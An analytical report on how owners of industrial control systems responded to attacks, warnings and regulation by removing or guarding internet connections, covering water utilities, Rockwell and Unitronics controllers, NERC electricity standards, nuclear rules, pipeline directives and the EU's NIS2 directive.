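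Partial separation helps too. The SANS Institute reports that intrusions in 2025 were slower and easier to notice where owners had divided their networks well. Stuxnet reached centrifuges that had no outside link, but very few attackers could arrange what it required. eWeek's *FBI Wishes for a Network Security Utopia That Can Never Exist* therefore exaggerates when it cites Stuxnet to argue that separation provides only "the illusion of security".

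Other owners plan to cut their links only in an emergency. Zorz reports that 38% of the security chiefs in the 2026 SANS survey expected to be able to run indefinitely on "islanded" control systems if attackers took over the office network. The survey included few chiefs, and because only 14% reported routine technical tests, these expectations are mostly untested.

#### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, relies on its hardware to keep data from flowing back into the plant. In a typical design, an optical fibre joins a computer on the plant's side, which has a light transmitter but no receiver, to one on the office side, which has a receiver but no transmitter. An intruder who controls the office computer can change its software but can't send data back through the fibre, because the computer has no part that can transmit light.

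Most network software is designed to receive a reply confirming that each message arrived, but no reply is possible here. The plant-side computer therefore collects readings from the historian in the normal way, numbers them and sends them with extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. The office-side computer rebuilds a copy of the historian for managers and analysts to query. The receiver can't request a message again if too much of it is lost, so the sender may repeat important data.

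A plant with a one-way gateway isn't air-gapped, because data still leaves it. The gateway would suit an AI system that only predicts when a pump will fail, but not a supplier who needs to correct a program from another city. Software updates still have to get in, often on an engineer's laptop. If the owner keeps the supplier's VPN for those jobs, an intruder can bypass the gateway through it.

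## What operators did after attacks and warnings

Since 2015, several waves of attacks have given operators a reason to cut or protect their outside network connections, and government agencies have repeatedly advised them to do so. Some operators acted within weeks, mostly when attackers hit the product they used or an official contacted them about their own equipment. General warnings seem to have had much less effect. The number of exposed controllers from Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer, fell by only about 10% a year between 2020 and 2026. Operators could also follow most of the advice by adding a login or a gateway, which makes an intrusion harder but leaves a network path in place.

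### Ukraine and the Unitronics controllers

In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff restored the supply by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

It is hard to measure how many grid companies elsewhere disconnected anything in response. The surveys by Mirian's and Mladenov's groups found more exposed devices using DNP3, a protocol for electricity and water systems, in 2024 than three months after the first blackout. They show no sign of mass disconnection, but they are weak evidence because the intruders in Ukraine came through the companies' office networks. A grid company that learned from the attack would have changed its firewalls and remote logins, which a scan for exposed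 devices can't detect.

The response to a later campaign is easier to follow. In November 2023, attackers replaced the displays on PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics with a message saying they had chosen the equipment because it was made in Israel. One victim was a booster station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a report by Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, lists other victims, including a brewery, a public aquarium and a water utility in Ireland, where the disruption lasted two days.

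Forescout counted more than 1,800 exposed Unitronics PLCs worldwide that November and 937 in early February, a fall of almost half. CISA issued an alert while the press was covering the attacks, so the effect of the alert can't be separated from the effect of the attacks themselves.

In Israel, exposure of Unitronics devices began to fall in early 2022, when attackers first hit them there. In the United States it began to fall only at the end of 2023, although the product was the same and the Israeli incidents were public. American owners either had not heard of the earlier attacks or waited for one at home before acting. Forescout argues that the Aliquippa attack could have been avoided if American authorities had paid attention in 2022. That assumes a warning about farms and parcel depots in Israel would have led a water authority in Pennsylvania to act, which is doubtful.

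More than 900 of the PLCs were still online after the publicity. Some were inside industrial boilers, brewing equipment and oil-pump controllers that other firms had assembled and sold as finished units. Most owners of such units probably didn't know that they contained a Unitronics PLC, let alone an exposed one, so they could read about the attacks and reasonably conclude that their equipment wasn't affected.

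### The campaigns of 2026

In April 2026, American agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were targeting internet-facing programmable logic controllers (PLCs), including Rockwell's. In the joint advisory, which they updated on 22 July, the FBI (2026) and its partners told owners to take PLCs off the open internet. The EPA told water systems in a notice that the improvements often required new procedures rather than expensive equipment, so utilities with few technical resources could make them too.

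Less than a week after the update, attackers began locking water utilities out of their controllers. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two campaigns. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation found that its controllers' programs had changed. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the affected equipment included two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, according to Forescout (2026), though no city in the state reported worse water quality. Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) reports that some utilities elsewhere switched to manual operation and told residents to boil their water.

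Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, and the count later rose to at least 12 states. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes CISA's total for July as "over 100 internet-exposed systems". SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with the 30 July alert, in which CISA described boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

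The victims' IT teams acted quickly, and ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits them with isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health. But what a utility disconnects during an attack doesn't reliably predict what it will leave disconnected afterwards, especially if it has too few people to run the plant by hand for long.

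Other operators showed no visible response in the first week. Forescout found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers on 3 August, up from 4,169 in June. Twenty-two of them were in cities the attackers had targeted, though CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* notes that Forescout did not say the affected utilities owned them.

A week is very little time for a town to find a forgotten modem, choose a gateway and get the integrator to visit. The Unitronics count took two months to halve. Geller (2026), summarising Censys' annual report in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, wrote in October that hacking campaigns hadn't "made much of a dent" in exposure. The report's main comparison for control systems runs from 2024 to early 2026, before the July attacks. It is fair evidence about earlier campaigns, but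 the lasting response to the July attacks is still unknown.

On 21 August, CISA changed the kind of advice it gave, publishing what Paganini calls a how-to guide for organisations to find their own exposed equipment. This is more useful to an owner who has no record of a modem than another instruction to disconnect it.

### Rockwell controllers from 2020 to 2026

Rockwell's controllers make a good test of general warnings because Forescout has counts for the same equipment, from the same search service (Shodan), over more than six years. The count peaked at 7,814 in March 2020 and reached its low of 4,169 in June 2026, 6.25 years later. If it shrank by the same fraction r every year, then

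4,169 = 7,814 × (1 − r)^6.25

which gives r ≈ 0.096, or about 10% a year. The half-life, meaning the time the count takes to halve at that rate, is

ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − 0.096) ≈ 6.9 years

Starting from the August figure, the count would not drop below 1,000 until about 2041.

Even this rate slightly overstates the decline, because it is measured from the highest point in the series to the lowest. Measuring to August instead gives a fall of about 8.5% a year and a half-life of nearly eight years. The rise of 238 devices between June and August doesn't show that owners reconnected devices, since it is small enough to be noise from changing addresses and variation in the scanner's coverage.

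Comparing counts from different scanners would be a worse mistake. VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* gives Censys' count from around the time of the April advisory. (Allen-Bradley is a Rockwell brand.) Comparing that count with Shodan's 4,407 in August would suggest a 16% fall over a summer of attacks, but Shodan's own count had risen slightly since June.

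In September 2018, May 2024 and March 2026, Rockwell told its customers not to connect controllers directly to the internet. Ordinary replacement, rather than these notices, may explain a good part of the decline in exposure. If a controller lasts 20 years, about 5% of them retire each year. Exposure would then fall at roughly half the observed rate even if owners left every working controller as it was, provided that installers connected the new ones more carefully.

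On the other hand, the count might have risen without the warnings. Forescout, also using Shodan, found that exposed Modbus devices increased by 48% and exposed Siemens S7 devices more than doubled between 2017 and 2024. Nobody has separated these effects, so the 10% rate of decline doesn't measure what the warnings achieved.

Exposure across the United States fell at about the same rate. Shodan counted nearly 56,000 exposed control systems there in June 2017 and 30,000 in January 2024, a decline of about 9% a year. The world total dropped by less than 10% over the same period, but changes varied widely by country. Canada and Britain each fell by 45%, while Spain rose by 82%, Italy by 58% and Japan by 372%. The countries where exposure almost halved had received plenty of official warnings, but so had some of the countries where it grew.

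Two of the steeper falls followed specific alerts. The number of Lantronix devices, which connect older serial equipment to a network, fell by 70% after a researcher found thousands of them leaking passwords in late 2017 and governments issued alerts. The number of devices using the building protocol Niagara Fox also fell by 70%, and Forescout links part of this to an FBI alert in December 2019. But counts that Mirian's and Mladenov's groups made by other means show a fall of only about a fifth for Niagara Fox between 2016 and 2024, so much of the 70% may reflect changes in what Shodan could detect.

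### Four hundred water screens

The fastest known success began in October 2024, when a routine search by researchers at Censys turned up nearly 400 web servers whose security certificates contained the word "SCADA". The servers were human-machine interfaces (HMIs) for American water facilities, all running the same product. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025) reports that 95 required a login, 264 let anyone view the process, and 40 let anyone control it.

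Censys doubted that utilities would respond well to a message from a company they had never dealt with, so on 8 October it gave the list to the EPA instead. It also told the software's maker, whose reply was "polite but tepid". The EPA started with the roughly 300 systems that were open to viewing or control and brought in its regional offices to help the utilities. It also contacted the maker, which then began urgently helping its customers.

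Nine days after receiving the list, the EPA confirmed that 24% of the systems were protected. By mid-November the figure was 58%, and by May 2025 fewer than 20 systems were still open to viewing or control. Censys checked this with its own scans, searching for the certificate and the owner's name on the page because IP addresses change.

EPA and CISA's *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024) is dated 13 December. Owners had already secured more than half of the systems by then, so its general advice can't explain the early progress.

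Conditions for reaching operators were unusually good. Each page named its owner and location, and a single manufacturer could contact every customer. The EPA was offering help, and because it also regulates drinking water, a small utility is likely to return its call.

The result also doesn't show that owners will give up a connection when asked, because a system left the list of open ones if its owner either took it off the internet or put a login in front of it. Either change takes write access away from strangers, but a login leaves the network path in place and lets staff keep controlling the system remotely.

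An earlier effort went less well. Forescout identified dozens of owners of exposed PLCs from two other manufacturers, Schneider Electric and Wago, and reported them to CISA. A year later, about half of the PLCs still had the same ports open. About 30% were no longer on the internet, and the other 20% were still online but had closed the port for industrial commands. Some of the 30% may have changed address rather than gone offline.

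Forescout suggests that these owners moved more slowly than Unitronics users because nobody had yet attacked their equipment on a large scale. That may be part of the reason, but most of the water utilities on Censys' list acted within weeks even though their product had not been attacked on a large scale either. Whether a warning sent to CISA reached the plant probably matters more, but there is no public count of how many did.

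| Equipment | What prompted the change | Period | Change | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water HMIs open to viewing or control | EPA and the maker contacted owners | October 2024 to May 2025 | Over 300 to under 20 | Under 2 months |
| Unitronics PLCs, worldwide | Attacks, an alert and press coverage | November 2023 to February 2024 | Over 1,800 to 937 | Just over 2 months |
| Schneider and Wago PLCs | A report to CISA | About a year | Half closed the port or went offline | 1 year |
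| Rockwell controllers, worldwide | General warnings | March 2020 to June 2026 | 7,814 to 4,169 | 7 years |

The half-lives are only a way to compare the cases, and the rate of decline may not stay constant. The owners of the 937 remaining Unitronics PLCs, for example, may well have been harder to reach, in which case the next halving would take longer.

### Why a warning often misses the owner

More than 70% of the exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States are on mobile networks, where the IP address identifies the phone company, not the plant. A researcher who wants to warn the owner can't tell who it is unless the device reveals a name.

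The carrier presumably knows who pays for the SIM card, but the bill may go to an integrator with hundreds of modems or to a clerk at the town hall, and the carrier has little reason to investigate. Regular notification services face the same problem. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* lists the exposed devices on a recipient's network and urges the recipient to block access immediately. That advice suits a factory that runs its own network, but a phone company can't easily tell a forgotten modem from one that a utility relies on. Censys calls this the "exposure notification gap".

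Patient investigation can sometimes establish where exposed equipment is and who is responsible for it. Forescout located almost 100 small solar installations in Turkey because their routers' names included place names. It also traced exposed PLCs at five small French hydroelectric stations, with at least three different owners, to a single subcontractor, and then found another exposed PLC at a much larger station.

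Contacting integrators is a promising first step because one integrator could fix many sites at once. The FBI and EPA noticed similar network setups from outside suppliers at several of the July victims. But an integrator may be reluctant to help if that means admitting to many customers that it connected their pumps badly.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) notes that large campaigns to warn about vulnerabilities have had disappointing results, because it is hard to reach the right party and then hard to get that party to act. The paper studies a more forceful method, quarantining a vulnerable device until its owner fixes it.

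A phone company could in principle do this to an exposed PLC, and the owner would certainly notice. But it might also cut off an operator's only view of a distant pump during a storm. A less disruptive option, which Forescout recommends, is to move the modem to a private section of the carrier's network that only staff can reach. However, someone has to request the move, and nobody can find the person who should do so.

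### Successful warnings and a flat total

Worldwide exposure has hardly moved, but warnings could still be working when they reach the owner, because the successes involved few devices. The roughly 300 water HMIs are about 0.2% of the 134,000 exposed hosts that Censys counts, and the Unitronics PLCs that disappeared would add less than 1%.

New connections also replace the ones that owners remove. If owners everywhere took 10% of those hosts offline each year, as with Rockwell controllers, installers would have to add about 13,000 a year to keep the total level. Calling owners about their existing equipment doesn't stop integrators from connecting new equipment elsewhere.

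The flat total is the better guide to what happens by default, since most owners never get a call, but the water HMIs are better evidence about why so much equipment is exposed. If most of those utilities had already weighed the danger and accepted it, a warning should have changed little. Because so many acted within weeks, ignorance seems to have been a bigger cause than indifference, at least for this product. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some managers may have acted only because a call from the EPA would make it much harder to claim ignorance after an accident.

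Operators would probably be slower to give up remote access altogether than to require a login. Logging in takes an operator a few seconds a day, but going offline may mean hiring someone. Braham took its treatment plant off the internet only after attackers had shut down the controls.

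## How far regulation reduced the connections

Regulators can fine some owners, or take away their licences, for ignoring a warning. Regulation has mostly led these owners to guard their outside connections, and only occasionally to remove them. American nuclear plants isolated their most important systems. Electricity companies kept most of their connections and put firewalls in front of them, and some rearranged their equipment so that fewer rules applied. American water utilities, the main targets of the 2026 attacks, face almost no federal rules about connections.

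### Nuclear plants

In March 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the strictest American rule, 10 CFR 73.54, which requires nuclear power plants to protect the computers and networks that support their safety, security and emergency functions. The wording is looser than the rule's reputation suggests, requiring "high assurance" of protection against cyber attacks without mentioning air gaps or one-way gateways. The isolation comes from the security plan that each plant had to write, which became a condition of the plant's licence once the NRC approved it.

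The NRC published guidance for these plans in January 2010, and the industry's trade body wrote a template. Both put the safety and security systems behind a boundary that data can cross only outwards. By the end of 2012, plants had to install a one-way gateway at that boundary or have no link across it. They also had to control the laptops and memory sticks that staff carry past it. Plants carried out the rest of their plans over roughly the next five years, and NRC inspectors visited to check the work.

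In 2003, the Slammer worm spread from the business network at Davis-Besse to the operations network. The rule required any plant that still had a two-way link like that to a protected system to change it. This very probably undid some connections, but there is no public count. Many American reactors date from the 1970s and still had analogue safety equipment, with no network to disconnect. At those plants, the rule prevented new connections, because an owner who replaced an old panel with a digital one could no longer connect it to the business network in both directions.

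A similar rule may not have the same result elsewhere. A reactor has licensed operators in its control room day and night, so remote control would save little, while an accident could ruin the company. In the decision rule, S is small and L is enormous, so many owners would probably have kept their safety systems isolated without a law. A utility with two employees and a distant well is in nearly the opposite position. The NRC also had only about 65 sites to inspect.

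Even in the nuclear industry, owners objected to part of the rule. In 2014 their trade body asked the NRC to narrow it, arguing that it covered a lot of equipment with no bearing on radiological safety. They objected to the cost of protecting minor devices, and nobody was proposing to connect reactor protection systems to the internet.

### What the electricity standards require

The rest of the North American grid follows the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They became enforceable in stages from about 2009. Auditors check compliance, and in 2019 one group of companies agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. The standards cover large power stations, high-voltage lines and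 the control centres that run them. They mostly leave out local distribution networks, the kind the attackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015.

Since version 5 of the standards, owners have had to rate each control system as low, medium or high impact by how much harm its misuse could do to the grid. FERC called version 5 an improvement and noted that it extended the rules to more systems. Medium- and high-impact systems get most of the protection. Anyone connecting to one from outside generally has to go through an intermediate computer, use an encrypted link and give more than one proof of identity. According to Balch's *NERC Submits Remote Access Study* (2017), a law firm's summary, NERC found these protections largely effective against many of the risks of remote access. This is mild evidence, because NERC was assessing its own standards.

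Low-impact sites have a much shorter list of duties. The owner must "permit only necessary inbound and outbound electronic access", and the owner decides what is necessary. That wording does not distinguish between a supplier's engineer and a supplier's AI agent.

None of these rules prohibits a network path, and the data suggest that they didn't remove many. NERC's *Supply Chain Risk Assessment* (2019) used answers from 1,040 organisations, and the American ones were required to respond. About 87% of their locations had low-impact systems. Among organisations with only low-impact sites, two thirds of the sites had an external connection. The share was also about two thirds in the higher-impact categories, even though the rules there are much stricter.

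If strict rules had led owners to disconnect, the stricter categories should have had fewer connected sites. The comparison is imperfect because high-impact sites are mainly control centres, which can't function without links to other places, and because NERC defined a connection more broadly for low-impact sites than for the others. Still, these figures show little sign of disconnection.

The same survey offers some evidence that owners do little more than the rules require. NERC had expected companies with medium or high-impact sites to voluntarily extend their precautions about suppliers to their low-impact sites. Many said they wouldn't, and some companies with only low-impact sites said they planned no precautions because no rule required them. More than half of all low-impact power-generation sites allowed outside companies to connect. NERC excluded links that only send data out from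 that count, so these connections could carry data in.

NERC's *CIP-003-8 Electronic Access Controls Study* (2021) looked at how about 200 companies protected their low-impact sites.

| Main method | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Firewall | 89% |
| Physical isolation | 5% |
| Router with filtering rules | 4% |
| One-way gateway | 1% |
| Controls on dial-up access | 1% |

The study left out about 24 companies that had no relevant connections or no low-impact sites. Even if all of them were isolated, isolated companies would make up only about 15% of the total. NERC judged the protection generally adequate, though the pandemic kept its staff from visiting any site. Some companies let suppliers stay connected continuously without monitoring the logs. A few relied on non-disclosure agreements to control suppliers' access, though such agreements don't stop intruders.

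A properly configured firewall of this kind blocks unauthorized connections from outside, so a controller behind it would not have been an easy target for the attackers who locked water utilities out of their PLCs in July 2026. Mladenov's group found few exposed DNP3 devices, which is at least consistent with firewalls blocking such connections. But the electricity companies and their suppliers kept their own remote access.

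### How companies escaped the rules

Owners can comply with a rule that covers only certain equipment by protecting that equipment or by making sure it no longer qualifies. Anderson and Fuloria quoted an informant who described the electricity standards as "a giant exercise in avoidance". The avoidance made the grid more dangerous in some ways and safer in others.

The clearest harm came from the loss of black-start capability, the ability of a power station to start when the grid has no power. Most stations need outside electricity to start, so after a large blackout operators rely on the few that don't, such as hydroelectric plants, to restart the rest. The early standards classed any generating plant with this ability as critical. According to Anderson and Fuloria, it emerged at an industry conference in 2008 that plant managers were removing the capability to avoid the cost of compliance.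 Removing it made blackouts from any cause harder to end and did nothing to stop intruders. One regional grid operator was considering letting plants recover their compliance costs, which would have removed the incentive.

Companies could also decide that they owned nothing critical. Under the first version of the standards, each company used its own risk assessment to list its critical assets, and then the computers essential to them. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter from NERC's chief security officer, reported that only 31% of companies had listed at least one critical asset and 23% at least one critical computer system. Assante expected low figures overall because many of the companies were small, but only 29% of power station owners and operators listed a critical asset, and fewer than 63% of transmission owners did.

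Assante suspected a mistake in reasoning more than bad faith. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any one large component, so a company that considered its assets one at a time could honestly conclude that none was critical. But an attacker on a network might misuse many at once. He asked companies to start by assuming that everything was critical and then rule assets out. His figures show that the rules missed a lot of equipment, but not how many companies were avoiding the rules on purpose. In a letter about the same survey, FERC (2009) called the results a significant concern. It had already found that the standards gave companies too much discretion, and had ordered NERC to provide for outside review of the lists.

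Version 5 largely replaced company judgement with fixed criteria. For a power station, the usual dividing line is 1,500 megawatts, about the output of a very large plant. A control system that could disrupt that much generation within 15 minutes is medium impact, and one that could disrupt less is usually low impact. Owners of large plants responded with the "unit split". Suppose a station has four 500-megawatt units on a shared control network, so an intruder could stop all 2,000 megawatts. If the owner divides the network into four with no path between them, an intruder on any one can stop only 500 megawatts, and all four are low impact.

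Of the ways to avoid the stricter rules, dividing a plant is the most likely to have reduced risk. Alrich (2015), who writes a blog about the standards, argued that a fully divided plant is in principle the same as four small plants that share a fence, and the grid loses the same amount if one fails. *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), on Dale Peterson's blog, warned owners that they were exchanging an expensive but predictable compliance process for a much more open-ended analysis. They would have to show that no shared systems remained, and a plant has many, such as fuel handling, cooling water and the historian.

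The split leaves each of the four networks with only low-impact protection. If one supplier has remote access to all four, an intruder who breaks into the supplier can still stop the whole station, and faces weaker defences. So splitting the units reduces the risk if the suppliers are separated too. Other owners wanted the same option. According to a request filed with NERC, a different criterion, for plants that grid planners have identified as important, applied the full set of medium-impact controls to the entire plant even where the owner could separate the systems that mattered.

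#### Swapping one kind of link for another

The standards have always depended heavily on whether a link uses a routable protocol, meaning one whose messages carry addresses that let them pass between networks, such as the internet protocol. Under the current definition, the fuller controls apply when a system can be accessed from outside "via a bi-directional routable protocol connection" (FERC, 2025). This excludes one-way gateways, which aren't bidirectional, and arguably serial cables, which aren't routable.

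Anderson and Fuloria found that transmission operators soon began removing their internet-protocol links to escape the standards, while leaving dial-up, Bluetooth and serial links open. The first version of the standards did cover equipment reachable by dial-up, so a company that kept its modems may have been breaking the rule rather than escaping it. Removing the internet-protocol links probably reduced some risks, since Slammer could not have spread over a serial line, but a caller with the right number could still get in by modem.

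A cheaper workaround was to keep the internet-protocol link for nearly the whole distance and convert it to serial just before the substation. Alrich (2017) describes much discussion of this in 2014 and 2015, as the deadline for version 5 approached. NERC and its regional bodies made it fairly clear that a converter alone did not exempt a medium-impact system from the rules, but he points out that the definition itself didn't settle the question.

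A converter removes the internet packet around a Modbus message and passes on the instruction unchanged. This gives some protection, because an intruder can't probe the controller's web page or other services, but the intruder can still operate the equipment. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the attackers also wrecked the software in the converters at several substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control room.

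The rules were more lenient for low-impact sites. NERC's *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* includes a diagram of a serial link that crosses a wide-area network on its own isolated channel, and says that no electronic access controls are required. That is reasonable if the channel is truly isolated. But NERC's 2021 study found one company, among about 200, that carried its traffic over a routable network, converted it to serial before it reached the site, and then excluded the site from the rule. The other companies had no particular reason to report doing the same. About nine years after the argument started, NERC (2023) was still asking the industry whether it agreed with changes to cover conversion at better-protected sites.

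The share of sites with some network path was probably higher than the two thirds implied by the two-to-one ratio, because a site whose only outside link was serial could count as unconnected in the 2019 survey.

#### Later changes to the standards

The rules for small sites have since tightened slowly. In December 2019, NERC's staff recommended extending the supplier rules to low-impact sites with remote connections. Owners did not have to control suppliers' remote access to those sites until 1 April 2026, more than six years later, according to ABS Group's *NERC CIP-003-9 What Now Response Requirements Part 3*.

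FERC (2026) approved a further version that March. It adds requirements for low-impact sites with routable connections to check the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit, and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that owners should also have to act when they detect an intruder. One also wanted deadlines for acting, and compulsory separation of networks or an equivalent safeguard. FERC did not add these requirements. It noted that owners already need an incident response plan, and encouraged NERC to consider response times in later guidance.

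The new version is unlikely to make many owners disconnect. FERC estimates that each of the 406 small companies affected will pay about $34,000, including three years of paperwork, or roughly $11,000 a year. A company that saves more than that by running all its sites remotely will pay and keep its connections. The cost might lead a company with a single, rarely used connection to remove it.

Meanwhile, the industry has new reasons to connect. NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024) describes the shift from large power stations to many scattered wind and solar farms, whose owners need remote links to manage them. Some companies have also moved security functions to the cloud. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) says that auditors found companies using cloud services, including for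 systems that control who can enter or log in, without making sure the services met the standards.

### Pipelines after Colonial

Anderson and Fuloria had called the difference between American electricity companies and the nearly unregulated oil and gas industry a natural experiment. For pipelines, that experiment ended in 2021. That May, criminals used an old remote-access account, protected only by a password, to enter the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for five days, partly because it feared their ransomware would spread to the controls.

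The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had relied on voluntary guidelines, issued two directives within three months to the owners of roughly 100 pipeline systems it considered critical. The first required owners to report incidents and name a person responsible for security. The second set technical requirements, which companies criticised as too rigid for control systems, and in July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to focus on results. Owners had to divide their networks so that a pipeline could keep running safely if someone broke into the office network, submit a plan for TSA's approval, and test whether it worked. TSA can inspect owners and fine those who don't comply.

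This is a sensible response to Colonial, where nobody could be sure the two sides were separate. An owner can satisfy it with a firewall and a tested way to cut the link in an emergency, so it doesn't reduce the number of network paths in normal operation. People outside TSA and the companies can't tell whether it has made those paths harder to use, because the plans are confidential and TSA has published no before-and-after measurements. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives, which it had been renewing every year.

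### The water memorandum

American states regularly inspect public water systems, usually every three years for those that serve residents. These "sanitary surveys" cover wells, tanks, pumps and treatment. On 3 March 2023 the EPA said in a memorandum that existing law also required states to check the security of any operational technology and make utilities correct significant faults. The accompanying checklist included a question about whether the utility had removed unneeded connections between its controls and the internet. These checks would have drawn attention to such connections at thousands of small utilities that had never received a warning.

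Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, arguing that the EPA's memorandum created a new obligation without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Two associations of water utilities joined them and questioned whether sanitary inspectors were qualified to judge computer security. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Utilities were surveyed every three years, so only about one in eight would have been due for inspection before the suspension. The memorandum therefore can't have changed much, and its failure is little evidence of whether inspections would have worked.

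The withdrawal left in place a 2018 law covering water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Every five years, these systems must assess their risks, including those to their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA that they have done both. They don't have to submit the assessment or act on every weakness they find. In May 2024, the EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of this law. Braham, the Minnesota town that took its plant offline, is small enough to be exempt. The smallest systems the law covers had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June 2026, less than four weeks before the attacks in Minnesota.

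No stricter federal rule appears to have replaced this by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Lasky (2026) wrote in *America's Water Systems Are Still Too Exposed to Cyberattack* that technology, regulation and resources had all failed to close a security gap. The utilities' associations have supported a bill to create a NERC-like body for water, which would let the industry write binding standards under the EPA's supervision. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure owners to report serious incidents to CISA. The reports should improve the statistics, but the law doesn't limit connections. At the July 2025 congressional hearing where Zetter testified, Representative Bennie Thompson complained that CISA had stalled its work on that law.

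Some states go further. New Jersey, for instance, has required water companies to run a cybersecurity programme since 2017, but exempts those whose control systems aren't connected to the internet. Like the electricity standards, the exemption rewards owners for staying offline but also tempts them to argue about what counts as connected.

### Did a European law reduce exposure?

Europe is the one large region where exposure has recently fallen while a new law was coming into effect. Censys puts Europe's share of the world's exposed control systems at 36.5% of about 129,000 hosts in 2024 and 32% of about 134,000 in early 2026. In numbers of hosts, that is

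36.5% × 129,000 ≈ 47,100

32% × 134,000 ≈ 42,900

or a fall of about 9%. The rest of the world went from 81,900 to 91,100, a rise of about 11%. If Europe had grown at the same rate as everywhere else, it would have had about 9,500 more exposed hosts than it did. Rounding in the published shares could move the 9% by a point or two in either direction, but not turn it into a rise.

The NIS2 directive, which the European Union adopted in December 2022, is the obvious possible cause. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and some manufacturing to manage their security risks, including access control and the security of suppliers. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive doesn't prohibit remote connections, and it generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees and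 modest turnover. Much of the exposed equipment is at small sites on mobile networks, so a good deal of it may belong to owners the directive doesn't cover.

A directive binds companies only after their country puts it into national law, and the deadline for that was 17 October 2024. According to Censys, France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline in Europe's share.

| Country | NIS2 law in force | When companies had to comply |
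|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 18 October 2024 | First checks on the most important organisations due in April 2026 |
| Italy | 16 October 2024 | Basic security measures due in October 2026 |
| France | Not by early 2026 | No date; the Senate had passed a bill in March 2025, but the National Assembly had not |

The timing mostly does not fit the idea that NIS2 caused the fall. France had no law implementing NIS2 when Censys made its later count. Italy had one, but companies still had months before the security measures fell due. The timing fits reasonably well only in Belgium. Companies may have acted early, since they had known for three years that the directive was coming, and a French supplier to Belgian customers might have had to meet Belgian requirements. That could explain some of the fall, but the same explanation would work whether or not a country had a law, so it is not strong evidence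 that the laws caused it.

The fall is also harder to attribute to the directive because practically all of it happened in three countries. The directive applied to all 27 members of the European Union, and several had put it into law as early as Belgium did. The three countries' combined share of the world total fell by about 3.8 percentage points. If they began with 12% of the total (an assumed figure), they went from about 15,500 hosts to 11,000, while the rest of Europe went from 31,600 to 31,900. Other plausible starting shares give much the same result.

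Umbelino's figures for 2025 leave it unclear whether regulation reduced the connections. In Belgium, exposure fell between the first and second halves of the year by 42% for Modbus, 50% for KNX (a European building protocol) and 16% for Niagara Fox. It rose by 80% for BACnet, and he also noticed a spike in OPC UA. He thinks the pattern is consistent with owners fixing particular systems while building automation expanded. However, KNX and Niagara Fox are also used in building automation, so its expansion doesn't explain why their exposure fell. Some owners may have replaced one kind of building controller with another, which wouldn't reduce the number of connected systems.

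Evidence from other countries is mixed. Portugal and the Netherlands had no NIS2 law in force during 2025, and their Modbus exposure rose by 86% and 56% respectively, as would be expected if such laws reduce exposure. But Lithuania's law took effect on the same day as Belgium's, and the country's exposure on IEC 104, the protocol used to operate substations, rose by 107%. Umbelino warns that such figures for one protocol in one country show a general direction at best. Better scanning, new decoys or a change at one phone company can produce them.

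The same is true of the fall in France, Italy and Belgium. A mobile carrier that moved its customers' modems behind a filter could remove thousands of hosts from the count in a week, even if their owners did nothing. Censys says that NIS2 may be one factor, but that its data don't establish causation. That seems about right, though it may slightly overstate NIS2's role. A better test will be possible in 2027, once the deadlines for Italian and Belgian companies have passed.

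### Ranking the rules by their effect

The regimes below are in order of how strong the evidence is that they prevented, reversed or redirected connections.

| Regime | What it required of an outside link | How regulators enforced it | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | One-way or absent, for critical systems | Licence conditions and inspections | Prevented new two-way links and reversed some old ones |
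| Electricity standards | Guarded, more strictly at important sites | Audits and large fines | Most links stayed behind better protection; some moved to forms outside the rules |
| NIS2 in Europe | Managed according to risk | National regulators and fines | Possibly some reversal in Belgium |
| Pipeline directives | Possible to cut without stopping the pipeline | Approved plans, inspections and fines | Unknown; probably better separation |
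| EPA water memorandum | Checked in routine inspections | State inspectors, until a court suspended it | Almost none |

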